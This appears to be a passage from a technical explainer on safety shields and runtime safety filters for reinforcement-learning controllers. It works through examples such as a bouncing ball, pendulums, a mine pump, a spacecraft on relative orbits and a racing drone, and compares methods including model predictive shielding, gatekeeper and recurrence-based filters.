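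An empty winning region can also mean that no safe strategy exists, in which case no grid will help. Proving this requires a winning strategy for the environment. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for short strategies of this kind in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*. In one of their examples, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the system replies with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the system's second number must be both above 1 and below 2, which no whole number satisfies.

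### A shield for the bouncing ball

For the bouncing ball, "keep bouncing" means never reaching a state with p ≤ 0.01 and |v| ≤ 1, where the ball counts as stopped. Solving the game means finding the states from which the player can no longer prevent the ball from stopping.

Being able to hit the ball once more is not enough. In the 2023 model, the ball keeps between 85 and 97 percent of its speed at each bounce. Hitting a ball that is rising at speed v sends it down at between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4 metres per second. Suppose the player always hits the ball as it rises past a height of four metres, when a hit adds the most energy, and the ball always leaves each bounce and hit at the lowest possible speed.

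- A ball that would have risen to 4.2 metres passes four metres at 1.98 m/s. The hit sends it down at 5.78 m/s, and after the bounce it can rise to only 4.12 metres. After one more hit and bounce it reaches 3.96 metres, and the player can never hit it again.
- A ball that would have risen to 4.4 metres can rise to 4.46 metres after the hit and the bounce, so the player can keep it going.

The dividing line is at about 4.30 metres. It is higher in the actual game, because the player can act only every 0.1 seconds and usually hits the ball a little late.

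Penalties in training did not reliably teach a controller to respect safety limits. Brorholt and colleagues trained one to keep a ball bouncing, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop. It learned to hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes, but it was not safe.

### Sampling or proof

Building the grid model requires knowing which cells can be reached from each cell. Brorholt and colleagues compared two ways to find out. JuliaReach, a reachability tool, over-approximates the possible outcomes, so the resulting shield is safe but may be too strict. Sampling simulates the ball from evenly spaced points in each cell and records which cell it ends up in. This may miss possible transitions, so the resulting shield may permit a fatal action.

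On a grid of 3.6 million cells, sampling with 16 points per cell took 19 minutes and JuliaReach took 41 hours. With time steps twice as long, JuliaReach took 24.5 hours and classed the ball's starting state as unsafe. On a grid with a quarter as many cells, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy existed, while sampling produced a shield in just over two minutes. But sampling with only four points per cell on that coarser grid gave a shield that failed in testing.

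To test the sampled shields, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent act at random under them for a million runs. They chose a random agent because a trained one might rarely attempt anything unsafe. For the shield that took 19 minutes, they saw no failure and reported with 99 percent confidence that at least 99.9999 percent of runs are safe. The standard calculation for a million runs without a failure gives a slightly lower figure, 99.9995 percent, which they report for their other models. Each run lasts two minutes, so the lower figure still allows one failure in about nine months of continuous play.

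Energy is a better coordinate for the ball than height, because it stays constant in free flight. Using a grid over energy and velocity, Brorholt and colleagues computed a shield with only 650 cells in 1.3 seconds. On a grid over energy and height, every cell was marked unsafe, because those two values do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. The 2024 paper proves that changing coordinates preserves safety, but its software still finds the transitions by sampling, so the 650-cell shield has not been proved safe.

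Uppaal Coshy, the 2025 tool, automates the sampling method for any system modelled in the verification program Uppaal. For the ball, it computed a shield with 1.43 million cells in 218 seconds and then merged neighbouring cells into 2,972 regions. The 2023 method handled randomness by simulating the worst case or a systematic range of values. Coshy draws random values instead, so it can miss rare outcomes. Brorholt and colleagues then trained a controller under the shield and saw no failures in 10,000 two-minute runs. This puts the risk of failure below 0.053 percent per run with 99 percent confidence. A risk at that limit would mean an average of one failure every two and a half days of running time.

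| Shield for the ball | Cells | Computing time | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height and velocity, JuliaReach | 3.6 million | 41 hours | Proof for the model |
| Height and velocity, sampling | 3.6 million | 19 minutes | Statistical, from a million runs |
| Energy and velocity, sampling | 650 | 1.3 seconds | Sampling only |
| Height and velocity, Uppaal Coshy | 1.43 million | 218 seconds | Statistical, from 10,000 runs |

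A policy also performs better when its shield is in place during training than when the shield is added afterward. In a cruise-control task from the 2023 paper, a policy trained under a pre-shield had a cost of 6,912. A policy shielded only after training had a cost of 11,371, because it had learned behavior that the shield then had to correct.

### An invariant set in place of a grid

A grid over four state variables, with 100 divisions per variable, already has 100 million cells. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) describes the safe set with a polynomial instead of a grid.

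Their method first approximates the neural policy with a much simpler program. For an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program was

a = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

where a is the control action. The method then looks for a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

- E is positive at every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative at every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next when the program is in control.

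The states with E ≤ 0 then form an invariant set for the program. Zhu and colleagues searched for E using sum-of-squares programming, which is also used to certify tubes around a gait. If the search fails, the method divides the starting states into smaller regions and searches for a separate program and polynomial for each.

While the pendulum runs, the shield predicts the next state from the network's proposed action. If E would still be zero or negative in that state, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which the third condition guarantees will keep the pendulum inside the set.

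Zhu and colleagues tested this with a network trained for loose limits of 90 degrees and 90 degrees per second. They then tightened both limits to 30 and computed a new shield without retraining the network. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times without the shield and never with it. The shield overrode only 414 of the five million decisions.

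The safety guarantee is proved, but only for an approximate model. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pendulum's equations with polynomials and advanced time in fixed steps.

This design works well for balancing, where the program pushes the pendulum toward the state it should be in anyway. It would work much less well for a pendulum that must keep rotating, because each intervention would push the pendulum toward rest.

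### Safe loops that trap the policy

A shield for a moving task has to keep the goal within reach. Two changes to the robot's graph show what a safety shield misses. State 3, where the parcels are, now also has a door back to state 1. From state 2, the robot can now also drop into a basement, where it can move between states 5 and 6 but cannot leave.

The safety game removes only state 4, so the shield lets the robot drop into the basement. There the robot can circle safely forever but will never collect another parcel.

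Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, block such traps by including recurring goals in the game. They write the task as a GR(1) specification (short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1"), which has the form

(I ∧ G R ∧ G F P₁ ∧ … ∧ G F P_m) → (I′ ∧ G R′ ∧ G F Q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Q_n),

where → means "implies". The left side lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists what the system must guarantee in return. On each side, I or I′ describes the starting state and R or R′ gives rules for every step. The conditions P and Q must hold infinitely often, so they are Büchi conditions. For specifications in full linear temporal logic, the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For GR(1), it grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

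In the robot's graph, the only recurring goal is to visit state 3. The calculation starts from the safe states {1, 2, 3, 5, 6} and works backward from the goal:

- State 2 can reach state 3 in one step, and state 1 can reach state 2. No action leads from state 5 or 6 to any of these states, so both drop out.
- State 3 has to allow the robot to continue after a visit. Its door leads to state 1, which is still in the set, so state 3 stays.

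The winning region is {1, 2, 3}, and the shield now blocks the drop into the basement.

### When the assumptions fail

Assumptions about the environment can make an otherwise impossible goal achievable. One of Georgescu and colleagues' examples is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, but it must stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The system should also clear high water infinitely often. No controller can guarantee this if methane may stay forever. Georgescu and colleagues therefore assume

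G F (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane),

where X means "at the next step". The mine is then free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often, and two steps of pumping are enough to clear the water.

The original specification also assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two pump rules contradict each other and the shield has no valid action. A monitor pauses the system when it detects such a violation. The software then weakens the broken assumption to fit what happened and checks whether a winning strategy still exists. If none does, it weakens the guarantees as well. In the mine, the pump rule becomes "pump when the water is high and there is no methane".

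This repair procedure has two limits for machines that run forever. First, a walking robot cannot simply pause mid-step. Second, the monitor can never detect a violation of a liveness assumption such as "methane clears infinitely often"; it can only warn that methane has been present for a long time.

Georgescu and colleagues trained policies while the assumptions held, then tested them with one assumption broken. In the mine, the repairing shield satisfied the repaired pump rules in every test run, while a shield that kept the original rules failed in every run. The policy under the repairing shield also earned more reward than a fixed controller built from the repaired rules (−765 against −1,018).

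They also tested the method on the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The original shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once the supply reached 48 units. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped two rescue goals that were no longer achievable. With the repaired shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 on average, compared with zero under the original shield.

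These success rates cover only safety. For the mine, Georgescu and colleagues counted violations of the two pump rules, and for *Seaquest* they counted only whether the oxygen ran out. They did not measure how often the policies met their recurring goals. A policy can be safe and still achieve little. In *Seaquest*, policies trained with two other methods, which discourage violations in training but block no actions, also never ran out of oxygen in the test, but they scored only about 20 points because they had learned to take very few risks.

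### Why a reachable goal may never be reached

The repaired graph still allows the robot to avoid its task. In the region {1, 2, 3}, it can walk from state 1 to state 2, turn back, and repeat forever. Every time it turns back, the parcels are still two steps away, so the shield never intervenes. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that liveness remains achievable but is "strictly not enforced" by the shield.

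Könighofer and colleagues point out that keeping the goal reachable can be enough if the policy meets certain conditions, such as sometimes acting at random. Suppose the robot normally turns back at state 2 but picks randomly between the two permitted actions 5 percent of the time. It then goes on to the parcels once in every 40 visits to state 2 on average, and with probability 1 it keeps returning to them forever, though there is no limit on how long a single wait can last. Engineers usually switch off this random exploration when training ends, and a deterministic policy could then turn back every time.

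An ordinary safety shield can enforce the visits if they have a time limit and the state includes a timer. Suppose the robot has to collect parcels at least once every five steps. The direct round from state 3 through states 1 and 2 takes three steps, and turning back once at state 2 makes it five. The shield therefore lets the robot turn back once per round and blocks a second attempt. Adding the timer makes the game larger, because each state needs a copy for every timer value.

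Another option is a shield that permits only actions that agree with a single winning strategy. In the graph, such a shield would always send the robot from state 2 to state 3. This enforces the goal, but it leaves the learned policy little or no choice of action.

### Calculations that never finish

If the game has finitely many states, all these calculations end, because each round that changes anything adds or removes at least one state. With infinitely many states, the calculations may never end.

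Suppose that after each visit to the parcels, the environment picks any whole number n, and the robot has to wait n steps for the next parcel. Every run collects parcels infinitely often, so every state is winning. But an algorithm that works backward from the goal never finishes, because it first finds the states with no waiting left, then those with one step left, then two, and so on. A fixed time limit does not help either, because the environment can always choose a longer wait.

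Safety games can have the same problem. If a vehicle burns one unit of fuel per step and can never refuel, it will run out from every starting level, but each round of the calculation removes only one more level. The problem is worse for liveness because its calculation has one loop inside another. The algorithm must find all states that can reach the goal before it can remove those that cannot.

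GR(1) avoids this by allowing only finitely many discrete states, which Georgescu and colleagues call a limitation for systems with continuous motion. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) allows specifications with unlimited numbers but translates the numerical conditions into a finite set of true-or-false statements.

In one example, the environment supplies a number x and the policy outputs a number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9, and if x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the policy outputs y = 11 when x is 10. The shield must output a whole number above 9 and no greater than 10, so it replaces 11 with 10.

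Rodríguez and colleagues' shields based on winning regions cover safety specifications. They warn that computing the full winning region may not terminate, especially for liveness. They prove that a shield built around a single strategy is always computable when one exists, but such a shield can override harmless actions.

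## Backup policies that stop and backup policies that circle

A precomputed shield must be worked out for every state before the machine starts. Checking one plan at a time while the machine runs often takes less computation. Each plan ends with a backup policy, a simple controller that can bring the system into a known invariant set (the terminal set) and hold it there. As long as such a plan exists, the learned policy can act freely.

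### One learned step, then the backup

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced this method for machines with a known, deterministic model. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates one step with the learned policy's action.
2. From the predicted state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
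3. If this simulated run enters the terminal set without first leaving the constraint set, the shield applies the learned action. Otherwise it applies the backup policy's action.

A state is recoverable if the backup policy can safely reach the terminal set from it within N steps.

The pendulum with the weak motor can recover as long as ξ = θ + θ̇/ω₀ stays between −0.408 and 0.408. Suppose each step lasts 0.01 seconds, N is 100, and the backup policy applies the torque −2mgℓξ, cut off at the motor's limit. This torque shrinks ξ, and the angle follows, so the states with |θ| ≤ 0.1 and |ξ| ≤ 0.1 can serve as the terminal set. Now suppose the rod is at rest at 0.35 radians and a faulty learned policy pushes it outward at full torque. One step of this raises ξ to 0.384. The backup policy could still reach the terminal set from there in about 0.93 seconds, so the shield allows the push. A second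 push would raise ξ to 0.420, where the backup policy fails, so the shield rejects that push and pulls the rod back.

A run that starts in a recoverable state stays safe for all time, by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield applies the learned action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked that it is. If it applies the backup action, the system moves one step along a plan that works from the current state, so the rest of the plan works from the next one. If the plan has already reached the terminal set, the set's invariance keeps the system there. The next state is therefore recoverable in every case, and all recoverable states satisfy the constraints.

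The argument holds for any learned policy, and the backup policy doesn't have to be good. A poor one makes fewer states recoverable, so the shield intervenes more often, but the system stays safe. If a simulation takes too long, the shield can count it as a failure and reject the action.

Bastani's leading example is a robot that should run as fast as possible without falling. The terminal set contains the states in which the robot stands upright at rest, and a second trained policy stops the robot when it is running. The shield lets the robot run as long as it could still stop safely. After an intervention, the learned policy takes over again as soon as its next action passes the test, so the intervention may end before the robot has fully stopped.

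A single rest point is a fragile terminal set if the slightest push makes the robot fall, as with an upright pole. Bastani therefore surrounds each rest point with a region that a linear controller keeps invariant, and computes the region with sum-of-squares programming. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* that random disturbances require such a region even around a stable rest point.

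Bastani tested the shield on a cart-pole that should move right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The policy was trained on 200-step episodes. Without the shield, it never broke the limit in 200-step tests, but almost every state it visited in 1,000-step tests was unsafe. With the shield, the pole stayed within the limit in both tests, but the cart travelled less far in the 200-step test than it had without the shield. When Bastani removed the policy that returns the cart-pole to the terminal set, the cart could not leave that set and hardly moved.

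The guarantee is not quite strict for this cart-pole, because Bastani computed the terminal set from a polynomial approximation of its dynamics.

### Three filters built on a backup policy

In their April 2026 review, Kim and colleagues compare model predictive shielding with two other filters that rely on a backup policy: gatekeeper and one that uses backup control barrier functions.

| Filter | What it chooses | When it leaves the learned action unchanged |
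|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | The learned action or the backup action | Switching to the backup after one update interval would be safe |
| gatekeeper | How long to follow the learned policy before switching | Switching would be safe at some later time, up to a limit T_H |
| Backup control barrier function | The safe action closest to the learned one | The learned action already meets the barrier conditions |

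gatekeeper tries a list of switching times, starting with the longest, and keeps the first one that gives a safe plan. It then follows the learned policy and counts down to the switch. It can search again before the time is up, so the switch may never happen.

The barrier filter never applies the backup policy's action. It uses the backup policy only to work out which actions are safe. Let h(x) ≥ 0 describe the constraint set, and let φ_τ(x) be the state that the backup policy would reach from x after time τ. The filter looks for the action closest to the learned one for which

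d/dt h(φ_τ(x)) + α(h(φ_τ(x))) ≥ 0

at every τ up to the backup horizon T_B. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may therefore shrink, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. A similar condition requires the backup trajectory to end in the terminal set. In practice, the software checks finitely many values of τ. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that such a check is not a strict proof, because the trajectory could leave the set between the sampled points.

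Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the learned action in every state where model predictive shielding does, because gatekeeper can also choose the one-interval plan. gatekeeper also accepts the learned action throughout the interior of the region where the barrier filter leaves that action unchanged. This second result does not extend to the edge of the region, where the learned action may satisfy the barrier conditions for an instant without being safe for any length of time.

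In one simulation, a robot in a corridor had to reach a goal. An obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and started again each time it reached the end. The robot could hide in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding or the barrier filter, it retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid during the first pass, set off once it had found a later time at which it could safely switch to the backup policy, and reached the goal.

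The robot's ordinary controller, which stands in for a learned policy here, was in control for 87.5 percent of the steps with gatekeeper, 55.3 percent with model predictive shielding and 28.8 percent with the barrier filter. In a highway simulation, the figures were 100, 67.5 and 60.8 percent. The two stricter filters triggered lane changes even though the car's own lane was clear. These percentages are averages over only five trials per scenario. By testing the switching times in parallel, Kim and colleagues cut the average computation time of gatekeeper's longer search in the corridor from 10.86 to 1.30 milliseconds, about the same as for model predictive shielding.

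All three filters can still reject behaviour that would have stayed safe, because they test what the backup policy could do rather than whether the learned policy would stay safe without it.

Looking further ahead does not always help. Suppose a policy would safely drive laps of an empty track at 20 m/s forever. The brakes slow the car by 4 m/s², and the backup policy has three seconds to stop it. Stopping from 20 m/s takes five seconds, so the filters would reject any plan that switches to the backup during a lap. If the car started from rest, none of the three filters would let it exceed 12 m/s, however large T_H is. The engineer has to give the backup more time or choose a terminal set in which the car can keep moving.

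### When the backup has to keep moving

Some machines cannot stop, such as a fixed-wing aircraft, which needs airspeed to stay up. In other tasks, stopping is possible but dangerous. The robot in the corridor can stand still anywhere, but the obstacle would hit it outside the side pocket and the goal region, so Kim and colleagues include only those two areas in the terminal set. In the bouncing ball task, the policy fails if the ball comes to rest.

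The induction behind model predictive shielding requires only a terminal set that the system never leaves under the backup policy. A set of periodic motions can meet this condition, so the backup policy does not have to bring the system to rest.

The frictionless rotating pendulum is a simple case. Suppose it must keep turning without exceeding 12 radians per second. Take as the terminal set an energy band like the one described earlier, with

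21.62 ≤ E ≤ 52.38.

The lower limit corresponds to 2 radians per second at the top, and the upper limit to 12 radians per second at the bottom. The backup policy switches the motor off, which keeps E constant. A pendulum outside the band therefore never enters it, and the recoverable states are exactly those inside the band.

The shield keeps E inside the band whatever the learned policy does. The pendulum then moves at least as fast at every angle as one with E = 21.62, so the earlier limit of 1.29 seconds per turn still holds. If the terminal set contained only the state in which the pendulum hangs at rest, the backup could end the rotation.

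Aircraft planners have used moving terminal sets for more than two decades. *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees* (Schouwenaars, How and Feron, 2004) describes a planner for a vehicle that knows its surroundings only within a detection radius. Every plan must end in a "basis state", where the vehicle can safely remain indefinitely. The planner can therefore always fall back on finishing the previous plan and staying in its basis state.

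For fixed-wing aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest loiter circles, which the aircraft can follow until a better plan is available. In a test, an unmanned Boeing aircraft used loiter circles as terminal sets while exploring partly unknown surroundings.

The circle takes up a lot of space. Its radius in a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed and φ is the bank angle. At 20 m/s and 30 degrees, the radius is 71 metres, so an aircraft that turns left out of straight flight needs clear air 71 metres ahead and 141 metres to its left, plus a margin for the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

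A circle that is safe in still air may not be safe in wind. If the aircraft holds a constant bank angle in a steady wind of 5 m/s, it drifts 111 metres downwind during each 22-second turn. To stay above the same circle on the ground, it has to bank most steeply when it flies directly downwind, where its ground speed is 25 m/s. With a bank limit of 30 degrees, the smallest circle it can hold has a radius of 110 metres.

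Ground robots also need a terminal set that fits surroundings they have only just observed. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks to predict such sets. The design excludes detected obstacles from the predicted set, however inaccurate the network is. This alone does not make the set invariant, because a robot inside it may be moving too fast to avoid an obstacle.

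### A spacecraft that circles without fuel

Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which the terminal set consists entirely of orbits. A chaser spacecraft moves near a target that follows a circular orbit with period P. The chaser must stay at least R_min away from the target and must not run out of fuel. Let x be its distance from the target in the outward direction, away from the central body, and y its distance along the target's orbit. With the engines off and n = 2π/P, the equations of motion are

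ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ, ÿ = −2nẋ.

Suppose that at some moment the chaser's velocity satisfies

ẋ = (n/2)y and ẏ = −2nx.

Both conditions then continue to hold. The difference ẋ − (n/2)y changes at the rate

3n²x + 2nẏ − (n/2)ẏ = 3n²x − 4n²x + n²x = 0,

and ẏ + 2nx changes at the rate −2nẋ + 2nẋ = 0. The path is an ellipse around the target, because x² + y²/4 also stays constant:

d/dt(x² + y²/4) = 2xẋ + yẏ/2 = nxy − nxy = 0.

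Call this constant b². The squared distance to the target is then

x² + y² = b² + ¾y² ≥ b².

The chaser is closest when y = 0, at distance b, and furthest when x = 0, at distance 2b. On any ellipse with b ≥ R_min, it therefore never violates the distance limit. It also uses no fuel and returns to each point of the ellipse once per period P.

The chaser can also stop relative to the target, but it can stay there without using its engines only where x = 0, directly ahead of or behind the target on the same orbit. If it stops 100 metres further out, it has to cancel an acceleration of 3n²x. For a 92-minute orbit this is only 0.0004 m/s², but cancelling it takes 2.1 m/s of velocity change per orbit. The fuel eventually runs out, so this position cannot belong to a terminal set.

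If the chaser's task is to inspect the target from all sides, an elliptical backup lets the inspection continue, while a backup that parks the chaser ahead of the target interrupts it.

The ellipses fill only a thin surface in the state space, so almost any error moves the chaser off it. If ẏ is wrong by δ, the centre of the ellipse drifts along the orbit at an average speed of 3δ. For an ellipse with b = 100 metres, an error of one millimetre per second causes a drift of about 17 metres per orbit, so one end of the ellipse reaches the target after about twelve orbits. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a controller that pulls the system back toward the surface, or a larger invariant region around it, and cite a controller that stabilises a spacecraft on a set of safe orbits.

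### The cost of repeated interruptions

A robot doing a cyclic task returns to the same difficult place on every lap, whereas in a task that ends it may have to make a detour only once. A backup policy that stops the robot at that place can therefore stop it on every lap.

Engineers treated this drawback as a safety matter in designing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for the F-16 fighter. Its backup maneuver rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, so the aircraft keeps moving. The system backs up a human pilot rather than a learned policy, but the trade-off is the same. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. After tests in which pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they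 felt they had to, the designers decided that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance.

Filters that switch between two controllers can also chatter, alternating rapidly between them at the edge of the recoverable set. This can wear out motors and interrupt other equipment. A latched filter avoids chattering by keeping the backup controller active until a separate release condition holds, but each interruption of the cycle may last longer. Smoother filters, such as those based on barrier functions, avoid abrupt switches but require more computation.

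*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed backup action with a search for a more useful one. When the learned action fails the test, a planner looks for the sequence of n actions that visits only recoverable states and has the highest reward, including a learned estimate of the reward after the n steps. The robot takes the first action and runs the test again. If the planner finds no such sequence, the ordinary backup policy takes over. The safety proof is therefore the same as before, but the robot can steer around an obstacle instead of halting in front of it.

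The learned policy also improves during training. It receives a penalty for each rejected action and learns from the actions the planner chose instead.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, planning five steps ahead. They report 76 percent fewer interventions than with ordinary model predictive shielding, and a 29 percent higher return. The 76 percent figure fits their results for the eight harder tasks, which have moving obstacles. On those, their method averaged 21.3 interventions per episode and ordinary shielding averaged 90.4. The 29 percent figure is harder to reproduce, because the returns they list for all 13 tasks add up to about 41 percent more than those for ordinary shielding.

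The benefit varied widely. When the robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls, interventions fell from 239.8 to 24.2 per episode and the return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. With a two-wheeled robot and a plain moving obstacle, interventions fell only from 144.9 to 105.2. In many scenarios, ordinary model predictive shielding intervened more often as training went on, because the policy had learned to head straight for the goal and the shield kept pushing it back from the same obstacle.

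Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, if the planner has unlimited time to search, the reward lost through interventions shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. This bound falls slowly for typical values of γ. With γ = 0.99, five steps reduce γⁿ only to 0.95, so the theorem alone does not explain the large improvements.

Planning took 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimised code, which is too slow for a balancing or running robot. The training episodes also ended when the robot reached its goal, so the results do not show how often the planner would interrupt an endless task.

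### Stopping points and cycles that a filter creates

A filter can also change where the system ends up. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study controllers that, without a filter, would bring every run to one chosen rest point. They show that a barrier filter can add other rest points, always on the boundary of the safe set. There, the controller pushes the system into the boundary and the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion.

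Suppose a robot can move in any direction in the plane, and its controller sets its velocity to −x, where x is its position. Without obstacles, it always reaches the origin. Now place a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 0). At (3, 0), the controller directs the robot straight into the disc. The filter removes this velocity, so the robot stops. The problem is minor here, because the slightest sideways displacement lets the robot slide past. For some obstacles with inward curves, however, Mestres and colleagues find stable unwanted rest points under every controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

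They also examine unwanted limit cycles. In the plane, setting α(h) = ah with a large enough a rules these out, and every bounded run that starts in the safe set ends at a rest point. In three dimensions, a filter can create a cycle. In their example, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and every run spirals to the origin without the filter. With the filter, one run circles forever on the surface of the ball, on the side away from the origin, because the filter cancels the motion into the ball and leaves only the rotation.

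This cycle turns out to be unstable. Let p be the first coordinate measured from the centre of the ball. With the parameters in their illustration, a run that the filter holds on the surface obeys

ṗ = (1 − p²)(5p − 2).

The cycle lies at p = 0.4, and runs on either side move away from it. Runs with smaller p slide around the ball and reach the origin, while those with larger p approach p = 1, the point furthest from the origin, and stay there. The stable stopping point is therefore a greater practical danger than the cycle in this example.

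A policy that is meant to cycle can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a robot follows a closed path at speed v and corrects a sideways error e with velocity −ke. A round obstacle of radius r sits on a nearly straight part of the path. When the robot meets it head-on, the filter cancels its whole velocity. If the robot touches the obstacle at a small angle β to one side instead, it moves along the surface, away from the head-on point, with velocity

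sin β (v − kr cos β).

If kr < v, the robot slides around the obstacle and continues its lap. If kr > v, the sideways correction pulls it back to the head-on point, where it stays. At 1 m/s, with an obstacle of radius 0.5 metres, any k above 2 per second traps the robot. It then stays safe forever but never completes another lap. A proof that the learned policy keeps cycling therefore has to cover the policy and the filter together.

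## Safety filters that let the system leave a set and return

Some tasks only require the system to keep coming back to a set, and a filter that never lets it leave can make them impossible. One example is the one-dimensional drone of van Wijk and colleagues, which has to cross gaps without position information to reach its target. Suppose an ordinary barrier filter has to keep the drone out of these gaps, where h(x) = sin x is negative, with α(h) = h. It then permits a velocity u only if

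u cos x ≥ −sin x.

The drone can fly at its full speed of 1 until it is π/4 from the end of the first region. After that, the filter slows it so that sin x shrinks in proportion to e^(−t), and the drone approaches the edge but never crosses it. To avoid this, Van Wijk and colleagues designed a filter that lets the system leave, as long as it can return within a time limit T.

### When a system can always return

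A set C is controlled T-recurrent if, from every state in C, some control signal keeps bringing the system back with no gap longer than T. This is a condition on infinitely long runs, but van Wijk and colleagues reduce it to a condition on one excursion. Let the backward reachable set R_T(C) contain every state from which some control brings the system into C after a positive time of at most T. Their theorem says that a closed set C is controlled T-recurrent exactly when

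C ⊆ R_T(C).

If C is controlled T-recurrent, every state in C has a control that returns the system to C within T, so C is contained in R_T(C). Conversely, if C is contained in R_T(C), then from any state in C some control returns the system to C within T. The state it reaches also has such a control, so joining these controls gives a run that keeps returning to C.

The returns might get closer and closer together in time and converge to some moment t*, so that the joined controls never get past t*. Because C is closed, the state at t* is also in C, and the construction can continue from there. The theorem can fail if C is not closed. Suppose a cart always rolls to the right at speed 1, and C contains the positions from 0 up to but not including 1. From every position in C, the cart is still in C a moment later, so C ⊆ R_T(C) for every T. But the cart soon leaves C and never comes back. If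 C also includes position 1, the test correctly fails there.

### A constraint and a clock

Computing R_T(C) is hard for systems with many state variables, so the filter considers only the way back that a given backup policy would take. Let φ_b(T_b, x) be the state that the backup policy reaches from x after a time T_b, which is shorter than T. If C is the set where h ≥ 0, then the function

h_r(x) = h(φ_b(T_b, x))

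is non-negative exactly when the backup policy would have the system in C at time T_b. The filter combines two mechanisms:

- **A constraint preserves the ability to return.** While the main policy is in control, the filter applies the action closest to the policy's choice for which dh_r/dt + α(h_r) ≥ 0. This keeps h_r from becoming negative.
- **A clock enforces the return.** It measures the time since the system left C and goes back to zero when the system re-enters. When it reaches T − T_b, the backup policy takes over.

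The backup policy returns the system to C within another T_b, so the system is never outside C for longer than T. The main policy then resumes control. The method requires h_r to be non-negative everywhere in C, which holds if the backup policy would keep the system in C. The handover depends on the deadline, so the method cannot enforce returns that have no time limit.

A timely return does not ensure progress. Let T be 4 and T_b be 2 for the one-dimensional drone, and let the backup policy fly at full speed into a region that it can reach within T_b. Suppose the main policy enters the first gap at a speed of 0.5. When the clock reaches 2, the drone has covered 1 unit of the gap's 3.14. The next region is 2.14 units away, too far to reach within T_b, so the backup policy flies the drone back. The main policy sets off again at the same speed, and the drone repeats this forever. The drone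 could cross the gap in time at full speed, but the filter does not speed it up.

### A race past seven beacons

Van Wijk and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated racing quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The drone had to fly through two gates and see at least one of seven beacons every six seconds. Its forward-facing camera had a 30-degree field of view. With T = 6 seconds and T_b = 2.2 seconds, the main controller could fly the drone for up to 3.8 seconds without seeing a beacon.

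The backup took over twice. Near the first gate, it made the drone climb and level out until a beacon came into view, and near the second, it made the drone descend. The drone passed through both gates and never went more than six seconds without a beacon in view. This was a single run of a task that ends, so it does not show how often the filter would interrupt endless laps.

Each backup policy steers the drone toward a hover in front of a beacon. The drone can resume the race before it stops, but every intervention still directs it toward a stop.

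If a circling backup replaces the hover, h_r must change too, because it depends only on the state at exactly T_b. Suppose a robot can choose its velocity freely, and its backup policy drives it in circles around a beacon, with each circle taking exactly T_b. The backup then always ends where it started, so h_r(x) = h(x), and the constraint prevents the robot from ever leaving C. A circling backup therefore needs a test for return at any time up to T_b. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest approximating this test by combining several return times, but leave out the details.

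A patrol between two rooms needs a deadline for each room, and its safety filter has to check a single plan that covers both visits. Suppose a robot is halfway between rooms A and B, five seconds from each, and must visit both within the next six seconds. It can meet either deadline but not both, so two filters that each checked one deadline would not detect the conflict.

### Checking returns from simulated runs

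Allowing the system to leave a set also makes some properties easier to verify, because the set no longer has to fit the system's motion exactly. The pendulum box |θ| ≤ 0.1, |θ̇| ≤ 0.4 from the re-entry example is not invariant, but every run that leaves it is back within 0.32 seconds. To turn this into a proof of stability, define

V = max(|θ|/0.1, |θ̇|/0.4),

which equals 1 on the edge of the box. From the corner (0.1, 0.4), V first rises to 1.21, so it is not a Lyapunov function. Half a second after any start in the box, however, V is at most 0.68 times its initial value.

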